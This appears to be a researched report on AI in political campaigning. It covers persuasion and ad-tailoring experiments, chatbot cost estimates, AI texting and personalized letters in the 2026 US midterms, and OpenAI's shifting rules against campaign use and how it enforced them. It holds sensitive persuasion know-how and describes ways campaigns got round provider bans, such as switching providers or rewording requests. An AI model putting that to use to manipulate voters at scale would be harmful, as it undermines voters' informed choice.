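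Three language models wrote ads for women, men, people aged 18 to 24 and people aged 55 and over. Some ads used a style meant to suit the group. Others introduced a theme the group might like, such as nostalgia for older readers, or picked out details from the article that might appeal to them. The researchers ran the best of each kind for three days against a generic ad and an image with no text. The table shows the percentage of people each ad reached who reacted to it, for instance by liking, sharing or commenting.

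| Audience | Image only | Generic text | Tailored style | Tailored theme | Tailored details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 26 | 21 | 27 | 26 | 25 |
| Men | 21 | 22 | 20 | 24 | 21 |
| Aged 18–24 | 24 | 20 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Aged 55+ | 13 | 19 | 14 | 20 | 19 |

Tailoring did not consistently raise engagement. The only clearly significant result was that older adults engaged less with the ad in a style meant for them. Among women, the image without text did about as well as the best tailored ad.

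Tailored ads tended to cost less per reaction. The cheapest tailored ad in each group cost 10 to 14 euro cents per reaction, compared with 12 to 15 cents for the generic one. This comparison slightly favors tailoring because the cheapest of three tailored ads was chosen after the results were known.

None of these differences cleanly isolates the effect of the text. Meta's testing tool splits the audience into separate groups, but within each group its algorithm still shows the ad to the users it predicts will react. The results therefore reflect both the ad's appeal and the algorithm's choice of viewers. The test is realistic because an advertiser would face the same conditions, but it isn't a randomized comparison of messages.

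To study directly how the algorithm selects viewers, the researchers then ran ads with no targeting, so that only the content could influence who saw them. With the image alone, 63% of viewers were men. Adding text in a style meant for women cut that to 54%. Text that highlighted details for young adults raised their share of viewers from 41% to 49%. But two of the three kinds of ad written for older adults lowered their share from 14% to about 8%. An advertiser can thus steer an ad toward some groups through its wording alone, but the algorithm can also shift delivery away from the intended group.

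Tailored text can affect who receives a message even when it doesn't make the message more convincing. For voter profiling, this effect may matter more than the engagement results.

El Fraihi and colleagues also showed the ads to 800 people in surveys. Men, women and young adults most often said they would engage with the generic ad, although it had no clear advantage in live delivery. Older adults thought their peers would prefer the ad styled for older adults, but older adults actually engaged with that ad less. This is another reason to doubt studies that measure the benefit of tailoring by asking people which message they find appealing.

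### The cost of a persuaded voter

A persuasive chatbot could still be a poor use of campaign money if getting people to engage with it is expensive. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of persuading people this way. In its two survey experiments, Claude chatbots and videos were about equally persuasive. In the experiment with a follow-up, both raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points at first and 5 points five weeks later. The cost estimates use the five-week figure.

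The researchers then used three methods to recruit people to talk with a chatbot: ads on Meta's platforms, similar ads that offered $1 for a conversation, and Prolific. They compared the costs with those of unskippable YouTube ads.

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed effect, in percentage points | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, through Meta ads | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
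| Chatbot, through Meta ads offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

These figures come from the first version of the paper. The journal version, published in 2026, gives a range of $48 to $75 and the same $100 for traditional methods, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*.

The ranking depends almost entirely on how the study adjusts for people who ignore ads in real life. Chen and colleagues cut the ad's effect to 1% of what they had measured in the survey but did not cut the chatbot's effect. The 1% was the lowest estimate from 12 experts they consulted, and the median was 14%. At 14%, the ad would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbots. The ad is cheaper than the cheapest chatbot, at $48, if it keeps more than about 2% of its survey effect.

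Treating the two differently is partly justified, because someone who types replies to a chatbot is paying attention, while someone waiting for a video to start may not be. But the researchers found that people recruited through Meta engaged less than those on Prolific, so the chatbot's effect should shrink somewhat too. If it also fell to 14%, a persuaded voter would cost about $340 to $530. The researchers' choice makes sense for assessing a risk, because it gives the lowest plausible cost for chatbots, but a campaign should not rely on it to plan a budget.

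Newer chatbots are more persuasive, but not by enough to change this. In the later experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, chatbots had about one and a half times the effect of an ad on the same tuition policy, which would lower the cost from $48 to about $32.

Also, the "persuaded voters" in these estimates changed their opinion of a policy, not of a candidate. In the 2024 US presidential experiment, chatbots raised stated support for their candidates by 1.4 or 2.1 percentage points. At $2.39 per conversation, that is roughly $110 to $170 per vote, without accounting for any fading of the effect.

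Traditional methods are also easier to expand. The researchers estimated that a month of YouTube ads could reach 42 million people and gain 21,000 votes even at the 1% rate. Prolific has around 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would gain about 5,500 votes.

The researchers' estimate for Meta is higher, at 57,000 votes, but it assumes that the ads reach 130 million adults and that people respond as readily as they did in a small test. In that test, 8,253 people saw the ad offering $1, and only 73 of them (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. More than a quarter of the people who wrote one message never wrote another. The ads also came from a university, which people may trust more than a campaign.

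### Whether changed opinions lead to action

A campaign ultimately needs people to act. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults in which chatbots asked people to sign real petitions from groups such as the Electoral Reform Society and Compassion in World Farming. To sign, participants had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the group.

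The conversations raised the share of participants who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about something unrelated. In the first experiment, participants also gave an average of 8 pence more of their bonus to the group behind the petition. Another study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, reports that an AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children in text chats.

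However, the chatbots that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first petition experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Neither differs clearly from zero. With so few versions to compare, the researchers could have missed a moderate relationship, so these correlations are weak evidence on their own.

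Of the individual strategies, giving people facts about the issue changed opinions most, as in earlier studies, but increased signing least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies added 23.7. The models changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, but increased signing mainly among those who did.

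A campaign therefore can't assume that a chatbot that persuades people will also get the campaign's supporters to vote. Persuasion and turnout involve different people, and a voter file is more useful for turnout because it helps the campaign find likely supporters who vote irregularly.

Signing a petition is still much easier than voting. Participants could sign online immediately after a conversation they were paid to have, whereas a voter has to act days or weeks later. Hackenburg and colleagues did not measure turnout.

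### Votes gained under different assumptions

A campaign can use these results to put more realistic numbers into the calculation. The table changes one number at a time from the original example of 100,000 texts, 2% engagement and a 5-point effect.

| Change | Votes gained |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| 1 million texts | 1,000 |
| 10% engage | 500 |
| 0.9% engage, as with the Meta ad offering $1 | 45 |
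| 10-point effect | 200 |
| 2-point effect, close to the US presidential result | 40 |
| Personal data adds 0.4 points, as in Britain | 108 |

The estimated gain in votes varies widely because it depends on multiplying the share of voters who engage, the size of the effect and the share of the effect that lasts until election day. If 10% of 100,000 voters engage and an effect of 10 percentage points lasts in full, the campaign gains 1,000 votes. If 0.9% engage, the effect is 2 points and 40% of it lasts, the campaign gains about seven.

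AI may be less persuasive by text message than in a survey because text messages are short. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the AI normally wrote almost 300 words per reply. When the researchers limited it to about 50 words per reply and the speed of a human writer, its effect fell by 4.2 points and it did no better than debaters with extra coaching.

The calculation also leaves out everyone who reads the opening text and doesn't reply. If that text raises support among those 98,000 people by 0.1 percentage points, it gains another 98 votes, almost as many as all the conversations. Kalla and Broockman's average for ordinary campaign contact was 0.13 points, though the true figure could be zero. An irritating text could also lose votes.

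Tailoring the conversation gains eight votes in this example. A campaign would gain as many by raising the share of people who engage from 2% to 2.16%, but the ads on Meta's platforms give little reason to think that tailored wording would reliably raise that share.

Personal data could be more useful for choosing whom to contact. If a fifth of the 100,000 voters are persuadable and all are equally likely to engage, a campaign with a classifier that is right 80% of the time, as in the earlier example, would gain 80 of the 100 votes with only 32,000 texts. A classifier that accurate may not exist.

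## AI texting and other campaign uses in the 2026 US midterms

Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, texted more than 1.1 million voters and had a chatbot answer anyone who wrote back. Just over 10,000 people, about 0.9%, replied. By October, a growing number of midterm campaigns were experimenting with the same kind of tool.

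Most campaign professionals used AI for more ordinary work, such as drafting documents and summarizing research. In the best-documented case of messages written for individual voters, a congressional candidate in Kentucky sent paper letters to tens of thousands of Democrats.

### One conversation, from the list to the follow-up

Defend Our Courts, a political group, ran the Wisconsin effort with Convos, an AI texting company that launched in 2025. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), the group texted people it considered "undecided". Campaigns usually get phone numbers from a voter file and base labels like this one on a statistical score. If Defend Our Courts did the same, its list probably included many people who had firm views but were wrongly labeled undecided.

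The vendor then prepares the bot. *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, in the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections, reports that Convos' clients supply candidate biographies, platforms, policies and event details. In Wisconsin, the company used Taylor's voting history, policy positions and practical details about the election, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*. What vendors call "training" probably means giving documents and instructions to an existing language model. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes such bots as language models loaded with campaign-approved material.

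Republican strategist Eric Wilson told NPR that a person writes the first text in almost all cases (Javaid, 2026, *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*). Convos advises campaigns to keep that text to a sentence, an introduction and a question. One Wisconsin message asked whether the voter had questions about Taylor's record and continued, "I'm a virtual assistant standing by to answer your questions".

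The AI takes over when somebody replies. Convos' chief executive, Tom Carroll, says it answers within 30 seconds, in any language. Someone who asks about taxes gets the candidate's position on taxes and can argue with it. Requests for money or help come later. Andrew Missey, the company's other founder, argues in *AI Is Changing What Campaigns Should Expect From Voter Outreach* (2026) that people are more likely to donate, volunteer or click a link after a few exchanges than when the first message asks them to. The phone number stays active for the rest of the campaign, so a voter can text again with another question.

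The system also records what the voter cares about, and the campaign uses the answers to shape later messages. Convos gives its clients reports on the most common questions, concerns and frustrations. Such a report might lead a campaign to talk more about housing in its next ad, without treating any one voter differently. To follow up with individuals, the campaign has to store each person's answers in the voter file. A voter who complained about rent in September could then get a text about rent in October.

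Developers on the Democratic side were building a tool of this second kind for canvassers in spring 2026, according to Anchor Change, a technology policy consultancy. After knocking on a door, the canvasser records a voice memo. The software transcribes it, tags the issues the voter raised, drafts a text in the candidate's voice and queues the text for sending.

In a text conversation, though, most of the tailoring can come from the voter's own questions. The campaign uses the voter file to choose recipients, but the bot doesn't need a voter's age or party to answer a question about taxes. A campaign probably loses little by leaving personal data out of the bot's answers, since such data added only 0.4 points in the British chatbot experiments.

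### Who holds the data, and what voters are told

The list and the approved material go into the vendor's system, and the voter's replies pass through it on their way to the campaign. If the vendor rents a language model from a company such as OpenAI or Google, that company's servers process the conversation too. Neither Javaid nor Wisconsin Public Radio names the models these bots use. Another vendor, Akillion, lets its clients run their own models.

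Carroll told Wisconsin Public Radio that Convos differs from ChatGPT and Gemini because it relies solely on data from Defend Our Courts. But Convos almost certainly still uses a language model to write its replies, since it can answer unexpected questions in any language, and a model given approved documents can still make things up. Nathan Rifkin, who runs an organizing and fundraising company for progressives, told Javaid that this risk outweighs the benefits. He also worries that people could lead a bot into saying "some pretty horrific things" in the candidate's voice.

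Staff can also expose voter data by pasting it into an ordinary chatbot. Anchor Change warns that consumer versions often train on what users enter, while the versions sold to organizations do not. In its May 2026 survey of 68 campaign professionals, 23% used AI to analyze voter data, and 33% had no AI policy.

Convos encourages its clients to disclose the AI in the first text but doesn't require it, although some states do. Missey told Campaigns & Elections that some people have longer conversations when they know they are texting with an AI, but he called the evidence anecdotal. The Wisconsin bot calls itself a "virtual assistant," from which voters can reasonably infer that no person is typing, but not that the sender may keep their answers.

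Other campaigns disclose less. Among the professionals in Anchor Change's survey who used AI for material that voters see, 12% always disclosed it, and 31% either didn't disclose it or hadn't decided whether to. In a poll of 1,010 likely voters the same month, 78% called disclosure very or somewhat important.

Some in the texting business object even to disclosed bots. Josh Justice, the head of the texting company Peerly, told Javaid that AI texting is a lot better with a disclaimer but defeats the original purpose, which was to connect voters with people. Justice competes with the AI vendors, so he has a commercial reason to say this. But a text is worth less to a voter who values a volunteer's time and effort if software wrote it.

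### What the vendors' figures show

Vendors and their clients mostly report how many people write back. These figures vary widely.

| Source of the figure | Texts or recipients | Replies or conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend Our Courts, Wisconsin | 1.1 million recipients | Over 10,000 replies | About 0.9% |
| Vector Political, 2026 up to July | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 conversations | About 1% |
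| Vector Political, usual reply rate | Not given | Not given | 5% to 10% |
| Missey's example | 100,000 recipients | 20,000 replies | 20% |

The two figures from Vector Political, another AI texting company, are compatible. It says that 10% to 20% of those who reply exchange ten or more texts, which would be 0.5% to 2% of everyone contacted. The company probably counts only these longer exchanges as "conversations", while the Wisconsin figure counts all replies, some of which may have been demands to stop.

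Missey argues that campaigns need AI because the hard part of texting 100,000 people is handling the 20,000 replies. His argument depends on that 20% reply rate, which is illustrative rather than measured. At the Wisconsin rate, there would be about 900 replies, which a handful of volunteers could answer.

The Wisconsin conversations probably gained Taylor few votes. If each one raised support for Taylor by 5 percentage points, as in the earlier example, 10,000 of them would have produced about 500 votes. The effect could have been larger because many voters were still undecided less than two months before the election, but even 10 points would have produced only 1,000 votes in a statewide race that Taylor won by a wide margin.

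Missey wants campaigns to judge texting by engagement and the quality of conversations instead of by how many people open a message. But a long conversation, like an opened message, is weak evidence of persuasion. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector Political, told Javaid that some people talk to the firm's bot for hours. They could be undecided voters, committed supporters, opponents who enjoy an argument or people testing the software.

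Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher at George Washington University, told The Spokesman-Review that outside experiments, it will be "very hard to persuade people even to engage with these chatbots". The Wisconsin reply rate supports his view. Phone companies have also made campaign texts easier to miss. Apple, for example, now offers filters that can keep them out of a user's main inbox.

Many voters are already tired of these texts. Stefanie Party, a voter in Cleveland who was getting up to five political texts a day, told Javaid that even with personalized answers from an AI, she would have no idea who was on the other side. Jessica Alter, who chairs a nonprofit that helps Democrats with digital marketing, said political texting worked until campaigns overused it. Alter thinks AI texting might still help with turnout, but would rather use AI to find new ways to reach people than to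 rescue a channel they hate.

### Letters written for one voter

David Kloiber, a former member of Lexington's council, ran in the 2026 Democratic primary for an open House seat in Kentucky. Government Technology's *Congressional Candidate Uses AI to Write to Thousands* describes how his campaign tailored letters to voters' work, neighborhoods and voting histories, and linked each letter to one of a handful of bills he planned to introduce. Diane Arnson Svarlien, who translates ancient Greek tragedies, received a letter that praised her work on Euripides and her program that gives books to families.

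Kloiber and a friend, Tom Szczygielski, built the software with OpenClaw, an open-source project for making AI agents, which can carry out tasks in several steps. The process was as follows:

1. The software collected facts about a voter from voter files and web searches, and sometimes checked them against other websites.
2. It replaced the voter's name with a number.
3. An AI model wrote a letter in Kloiber's voice, based on his own writing and speeches.
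4. The software put the name and identifying details back.

The second step offers limited privacy. To write Svarlien's letter, the model must have been told that she translated Euripides and gave away books in Lexington, and anyone could identify her from those details. But the two men did most of the work on their own computer, using a powerful gaming graphics card. This suggests they ran an open-weight model, which would have kept much of the data away from any model provider.

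Kloiber said that using AI to generate a different letter for each recipient cost about $500 in energy, while the whole mailing, including delivery, cost just under $50,000. Neither figure includes the time he and Szczygielski spent building the software.

Neither man read every letter, and some contained errors. Mike McKinley, who works for the local public schools, wrote on Facebook that his letter had thanked his wife for her service as a nurse, though she has never been one. Such errors come from personalization, and they could offset whatever the accurate letters gained, since messages based on wrong profiles did worse than generic ones in the Oxford experiment.

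Even accurate letters made some people uncomfortable. Kloiber looked up the letters sent to people who had complained and found that most mentioned only their street and that they had voted in the last two primaries. Campaigns have used such facts for years without telling voters. Kloiber's letters stated them, whereas the Oxford researchers had told GPT-4 to use personal details without mentioning them, so findings from that experiment may not apply to letters like these.

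Other recipients liked their letters, and one praised Kloiber's concrete proposals. Svarlien recognized the AI writing immediately, although the letter had no disclaimer, and found it "funny and quirky". She still planned to choose between two of his opponents.

Kloiber lost, but that is weak evidence against the letters because he was already behind in fundraising and in the few available polls. Measuring the gain from personalization would have required comparing them with a generic letter about the same bills. A primary would be a good place to try that, since voters there can't rely on party labels.

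Kloiber and Szczygielski now sell the technology through a company called Overton Blue. In *Personalized Voter Outreach Can Be the Difference Maker in ’26*, a sponsored article in Campaigns & Elections, Kloiber writes that it gets "to know each person individually", so a veterinarian might hear about funding for animal shelters. He gives no figures on whether this wins votes. The company promises to keep each client's data separate, even if two rivals supply the same list.

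### What campaigns mostly used AI for

The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) surveyed 213 of its members in March 2026. In its *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), 57% reported using AI for work every day, up from 34% a year earlier. When asked how AI had helped them most, 38% chose drafting proposals, presentations and internal documents, 37% chose summarizing or analyzing research and news, and 34% chose brainstorming. At most 26% chose writing emails, texts or fundraising appeals. The eight uses in the results didn't include talking with voters or deciding whom to target, so the 57% figure doesn't measure how common those uses are.

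In Anchor Change's survey of 68 campaign professionals, 22% used AI for voter targeting and 18% for chatbots or automated replies to voters, compared with 65% for research and 59% for drafting. The 18% represents about a dozen people. Even if the sample were random, the true figure could be anywhere from about 10% to 28%.

Campaigns rarely talk about the AI writing that voters see. Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) excerpts a *Washington Post* analysis that found 39 congressional candidates had reported paying for OpenAI subscriptions. Wilson told the *Post* that people mostly use AI for emails, ad copy and scripts, and that no one is going to admit it. Political Wire's *Candidate Websites Are Filled with AI-Written Text* (2026) quotes an October *New York Times* story, which reported that many candidates who used AI tools had not spoken publicly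 about it.

A campaign that has ChatGPT write an email and sends it to its whole list is using AI for ordinary drafting, because everyone gets the same message. Other uses fall between that and Kloiber's letters. Push Digital Group, a Republican firm, planned to generate hundreds of versions of an ad automatically, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America*. A campaign could match those versions to groups of voters, but no ad would be written for an individual voter. The Wisconsin texts also belong in this middle category until a voter replies.

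### Republicans and Democrats

Republican consultants used AI more often than Democratic ones in the AAPC survey, with 64% and 49% respectively using it daily. With about 96 people from each party, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points, so the 15-point gap barely exceeds it. But the survey found a similar gap in 2025, at 44% and 28%, so chance is unlikely to explain both.

The parties also favored different tools. The table shows the percentage of consultants in the 2026 survey who used each one.

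| Tool | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 77 | 67 |
| Gemini (Google) | 48 | 56 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 45 | 34 |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | 16 | 33 |
| Grok (xAI) | 5 | 25 |
| Custom-built political tool | 3 | 14 |

Some of these differences may not be reliable. Anchor Change found the opposite pattern for ChatGPT, with 43% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans using it. Both surveys found that Grok users were mostly Republican.

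Axios reported in April that the Democratic National Committee barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but let them use Gemini for coding, data analysis and other tasks. An official explained that Gemini works well with the committee's existing software, and said that staff use of AI had risen under the policy. Many Democratic consultants, who aren't on the committee's staff, used both ChatGPT and Claude.

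Democrats had political reasons for caution. Wilson told Javaid that the main debates about AI, over its environmental footprint and effect on workers, are harder for Democrats than for Republicans. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the House in West Virginia, had drafted a proposal to block new data centers that lack local support. He told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI" and that using chatbots to text voters was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign. He went ahead because he wanted people to feel the campaign was listening to them.

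The named examples of AI writing directly to voters are mostly Democratic, including Parsi, Kloiber and the group that supported Taylor. This doesn't mean that Republicans used it less. Santalucia told Javaid that clients avoid publicity, partly to protect their methods and partly because they don't know how the public will react.

Axios describes Republicans using AI mostly for ads and analysis. The party's Senate campaign committee used it to make ads, analyze data and find new small donors. Republican strategists also used EyesOver, a program that scans social media for shifts in public opinion. One operative expected AI agents to start phoning voters to persuade them. Shamaine Daniels, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Pennsylvania, had already used an AI caller in 2023.

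Democrats also had more money for building new tools. As of October 2025, the progressive fund Higher Ground Labs had invested $50 million since 2017, according to Schneier on Security. Its Republican counterpart, Startup Caucus, had announced a single investment of $50,000 since 2022.

### After the election

Campaign strategists' first assessments after the November 3 vote were about who had adopted AI fastest. National Journal interviewed nearly a dozen strategists from both parties for *The AI arms race that could define 2028* (December 2026), and most thought Republicans had moved earlier. Several Democrats replied that their party had been more judicious. Betsy Hoover, a co-founder of Higher Ground Labs, a fund that invests in such tools, said that campaigns had "better figure it out" because the other side would use AI. None of these comments is evidence that AI tools won votes.

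Election results can't provide that evidence either. A randomized test could, but the most obvious design would probably be too imprecise to detect the effect. Suppose Defend Our Courts had withheld its texts from a random tenth of its Wisconsin list, and the conversations had gained 500 votes among about a million recipients. The effect would be 0.05 percentage points, but the comparison would have a margin of error of about 0.3 points, even with official turnout records for everyone.

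Randomizing people after they reply would be better. Half of the 10,000 could talk to the bot, and the other half could get a fixed answer and a link to the candidate's website. If everyone then answered a survey, the margin of error would be about 2 points, small enough to detect a 5-point effect. If only a fifth answered, it would be more than 4 points, and the test could easily miss the effect.

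The same method could compare a bot given a voter's profile with one that isn't, but few campaigns could run a large enough test. A campaign using a single survey question would need about 245,000 people in each group to reliably detect a gain of 0.4 percentage points. At the Wisconsin reply rate, it would have to text more than 50 million voters to find them.

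## OpenAI's rules for campaigns and how they were enforced

More political consultants in both parties used ChatGPT in 2026 than any other AI tool, although its maker, OpenAI, prohibits political campaigning with its products. Campaign staff may still ask ChatGPT for a memo or a speech, but they may not use it to mass-produce messages, choose who receives them or run a chatbot for voters. OpenAI has reworded the ban several times since 2023 and has enforced it unevenly. In the best-documented cases, it acted after a press release or a reporter's questions drew attention to a customer.

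### How the wording changed

OpenAI used to review what developers built with its models before launch. According to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026), it stopped making developers wait for approval in October 2022, and two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register their applications. Since then it has relied on automated and manual monitoring, so it has to spot a campaign's chatbot among all the other uses of its models.

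OpenAI's early *Usage policies* (2023), updated on February 15 of that year, listed "Political campaigning or lobbying" as a disallowed use, with no exception for campaigns. In *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user recalled that earlier guidelines had also prohibited fundraising emails by name.

OpenAI narrowed the ban in March 2023 but did not list the revision in its changelog. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies*, the new version banned producing campaign material in high volumes, aiming it at specific demographics and building campaign chatbots, with an exception for grassroots advocacy. Kim Malfacini, who helped write the rules, told The New York Times that campaigns could use OpenAI's tools and that the company was trying to stop "the scaled use". OpenAI added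 the words about high volumes after the Times contacted it.

The forum user asked what "scaled" meant. A few firms write most political fundraising emails, each for dozens of campaigns, and the user wanted to know whether such a firm could use GPT or only the campaigns themselves could. The user also pointed out that a separate OpenAI policy still barred people from publishing campaign content.

On January 10, 2024, OpenAI changed the wording again. It now prohibited campaigning and lobbying, including material "personalized to or targeted at specific demographics". Five days later, it published a statement on that year's elections, quoted in Mozilla Foundation's *A simple experiment by Mozilla generated targeted campaign materials, despite OpenAI's prohibition* (2024). OpenAI said it was still working out how effective its tools might be for "personalized persuasion" and would not let anyone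 build campaign or lobbying applications with them until it knew more.

In October 2025, OpenAI adopted one set of rules for all its products and dropped the details about volume and demographics. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) lists political campaigning with lobbying, election interference and "demobilization", which means discouraging people from voting, so a campaign that read only this document would again have found a total ban.

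OpenAI brought back the narrower meaning in a statement on the 2026 elections, which it first shared with Axios on May 27 (*OpenAI readies cyber, misinformation defenses ahead of elections*, 2026). By June it had also published a help article explaining the rule, and on October 20 it confirmed the rule in an update to the statement. The newest usage policies took effect on November 20, after the midterms. They keep the ban and let OpenAI grant selected partners exceptions to some of its rules, though the only example OpenAI gives is national security and law enforcement.

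### The 2026 rule

OpenAI's help article *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" that argues, explicitly or by implication, for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The messages can be text, audio or images. The restrictions apply equally to all users, including volunteers, advocacy groups and a candidate's own staff. OpenAI can restrict the accounts of users who break them.

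Campaigns may use OpenAI's products for what the company calls "human-directed work". This includes internal memos, research summaries, event planning, coding, budgets and data analysis. It also includes brainstorming slogans and drafting speeches, scripts and talking points that a person will deliver.

Nobody may use the products to:

- create campaign messages at scale, or connect them to a tool that sends them;
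- write individualized messages, or different messages for different groups, for distribution;
- decide which voter, donor or audience should receive which message;
- run a public campaign chatbot or an automated system that talks with voters.

The second ban applies even if a person reviews every individualized message before it goes out. In the same usage policies, OpenAI prohibits automating high-stakes actions in areas such as credit, housing and medicine only when there is no human review, so a bank can meet that rule by having an employee check each decision.

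Campaigns also have to follow OpenAI's privacy rules, which prohibit evaluating or classifying individuals by their behavior or personal traits, including by "profiling, or inferring sensitive attributes". On a plain reading, this covers the support scores that campaigns assign to voters. A campaign that asked GPT to guess each voter's party could break the privacy rules even if it never sent anyone a message.

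### One campaign's week

Suppose a House campaign with 50,000 people on its email list wants to use ChatGPT for the following tasks. OpenAI's rule clearly allows or forbids most of them, but not all.

| Day | Task | Under the 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Summarize a new poll for the staff | Allowed |
| Monday | Draft the candidate's speech to a union | Allowed |
| Tuesday | Write one phone script for all volunteers | Allowed |
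| Tuesday | Write a separate phone script for each voter | Unclear |
| Wednesday | Turn 5,000 canvassing notes into a report on common concerns | Allowed |
| Wednesday | Label each voter's record with that voter's main concern | Unclear |
| Thursday | Choose which voters should get a text about rent | Banned |
| Thursday | Write 2,000 versions of the text for staff to check | Banned |
| Friday | Write one fundraising email for the whole list | Unclear, probably banned |
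| Friday | Translate a leaflet into Spanish | Unclear |
| Saturday | Run a chatbot that answers voters' texts | Banned |

It is unclear whether OpenAI's rules permit the 2,000 separate phone scripts, because OpenAI allows scripts that a person will deliver but bans individualized messages for distribution. Volunteers would read the scripts aloud, but writing so many different versions also looks like the tailoring OpenAI wants to prevent.

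Whether OpenAI's rules allow the fundraising email depends on what "scaled" means, and OpenAI gives no numerical threshold. The campaign would generate only one text, which sounds like the "everyday writing" that OpenAI allows in its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). But 50,000 people would receive it, and "campaign emails" come first in the help article's list of prohibited examples. It is also unclear whether the rules allow the translation. OpenAI's election statement permits translation, but translating a leaflet also adapts it, and the help article warns against any workflow that "creates or adapts" scaled messages.

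The rules are even harder to apply to data analysis, because an analysis can largely determine who gets a message without naming the recipients. If ChatGPT labels 600 voters "housing costs", a staff member can filter a spreadsheet by that label and text all 600 in under a minute. ChatGPT has organized data, which OpenAI allows, and a person has chosen the recipients. The privacy rule might still apply to the labels. It seems less likely to apply if voters told a canvasser they were worried about rent than if the model guessed this from their age and address.

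Whether a request breaks the rule can also depend on its wording. OpenAI permits trend analysis, so a campaign may presumably ask ChatGPT which neighborhoods worry most about rent. Asking which neighborhoods should get a leaflet about rent would break the rule, even though ChatGPT could answer with the same list, because the ban covers audiences as well as individuals.

A campaign could also ask ChatGPT to write a program that scores voters, then run it on its own computer. OpenAI allows coding, and it would have little chance of finding out how the program was used because it would never see the voter file. It is also debatable whether the campaign would have used ChatGPT to "determine which individuals should receive particular messages".

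OpenAI's rules would clearly have barred two of the midterm projects from using its models without an exception: the bot that answered Wisconsin voters and the software that wrote a different letter to each of thousands of Kentucky Democrats.

### Action against customers

The first known case began in May 2023, when FiscalNote, a company that supplies data to lobbyists, announced in a press release that it would use ChatGPT to raise productivity in the lobbying and advocacy industry. Semafor reported that OpenAI told FiscalNote it could not advertise ChatGPT for politics. FiscalNote removed those lines and added a note that ChatGPT could be used solely for grassroots advocacy campaigns. It said it had never intended to break the rules.

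VoterVoice, one of the two products involved, helped interest groups send hundreds of millions of targeted messages to elected officials. OpenAI did not object to the other product, SmartCheck, which used ChatGPT to coach grassroots groups on their email campaigns. OpenAI was willing to confront a business customer over politics, but FiscalNote had publicized its plans, so it is unclear from this case whether OpenAI could find a customer that had not.

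OpenAI took stronger action over Dean.Bot in January 2024. We Deserve Better, an outside group supporting Dean Phillips for the Democratic presidential nomination, had hired a startup called Delphi to build the bot, which imitated Phillips's voice and talked with people on a website. Visitors saw a disclaimer that the bot was an AI tool and might get things wrong. One of the group's founders, Matt Krisiloff, had been chief of staff to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

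According to Spectrum News (2024), after The Washington Post asked about OpenAI's rules, Krisiloff asked Delphi to take ChatGPT out of the bot and use open-source technology instead. The Post published an article pointing out the ban, and late on Friday, January 19, OpenAI suspended Delphi's account. Delphi then disabled the bot. The suspension was the first time OpenAI was known to have restricted the use of its technology in a political campaign.

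OpenAI said the developer had been "knowingly violating" its rules against campaigning and against impersonating someone without consent. Delphi said it had mistakenly believed the bot was acceptable, apologized, and barred political organizations and individuals from its own platform. Because OpenAI cited both rules, it is somewhat unclear how the company would have treated a bot that spoke as an ordinary campaign assistant.

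OpenAI also suspended a chatbot that presented voters with an avatar of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., another presidential candidate. The bot returned after his campaign switched to another model provider, according to the Social Science Research Council. OpenAI can stop a campaign from using its models, but the campaign may be able to continue simply by switching providers.

### Indonesia's 2024 election

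OpenAI was much less decisive about Indonesia, which held national elections on February 14, 2024. The political consultant Yose Rizal had developed Pemilu.AI, an app that combined demographic data with material from social media and news sites. Candidates entered their priorities and how they wanted to come across, most often "humble" and "religious", and the app wrote speeches, slogans and social media posts suited to their constituency.

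*How Generative AI is transforming Indonesia's election* (Reuters, 2024) reports Rizal's statements that Pemilu.AI ran on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and that 700 legislative candidates had bought its services. Reuters could not confirm the sales. Asked about OpenAI's rules, Rizal said the app did not create political campaigns and only supported candidates' decisions. This defense is weak because OpenAI's rule at the time covered campaign material targeted at specific demographics, and the app wrote slogans for particular constituencies.

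Nine senior campaign staff told Reuters that many of the AI tools used in the election relied on OpenAI's technology, as Pemilu.AI did. The presidential candidate Anies Baswedan had a WhatsApp chatbot that answered questions about his policies. A volunteer group supporting Prabowo Subianto, the front-runner, had a platform that helped 15,000 volunteers follow online opinion and share AI-generated art.

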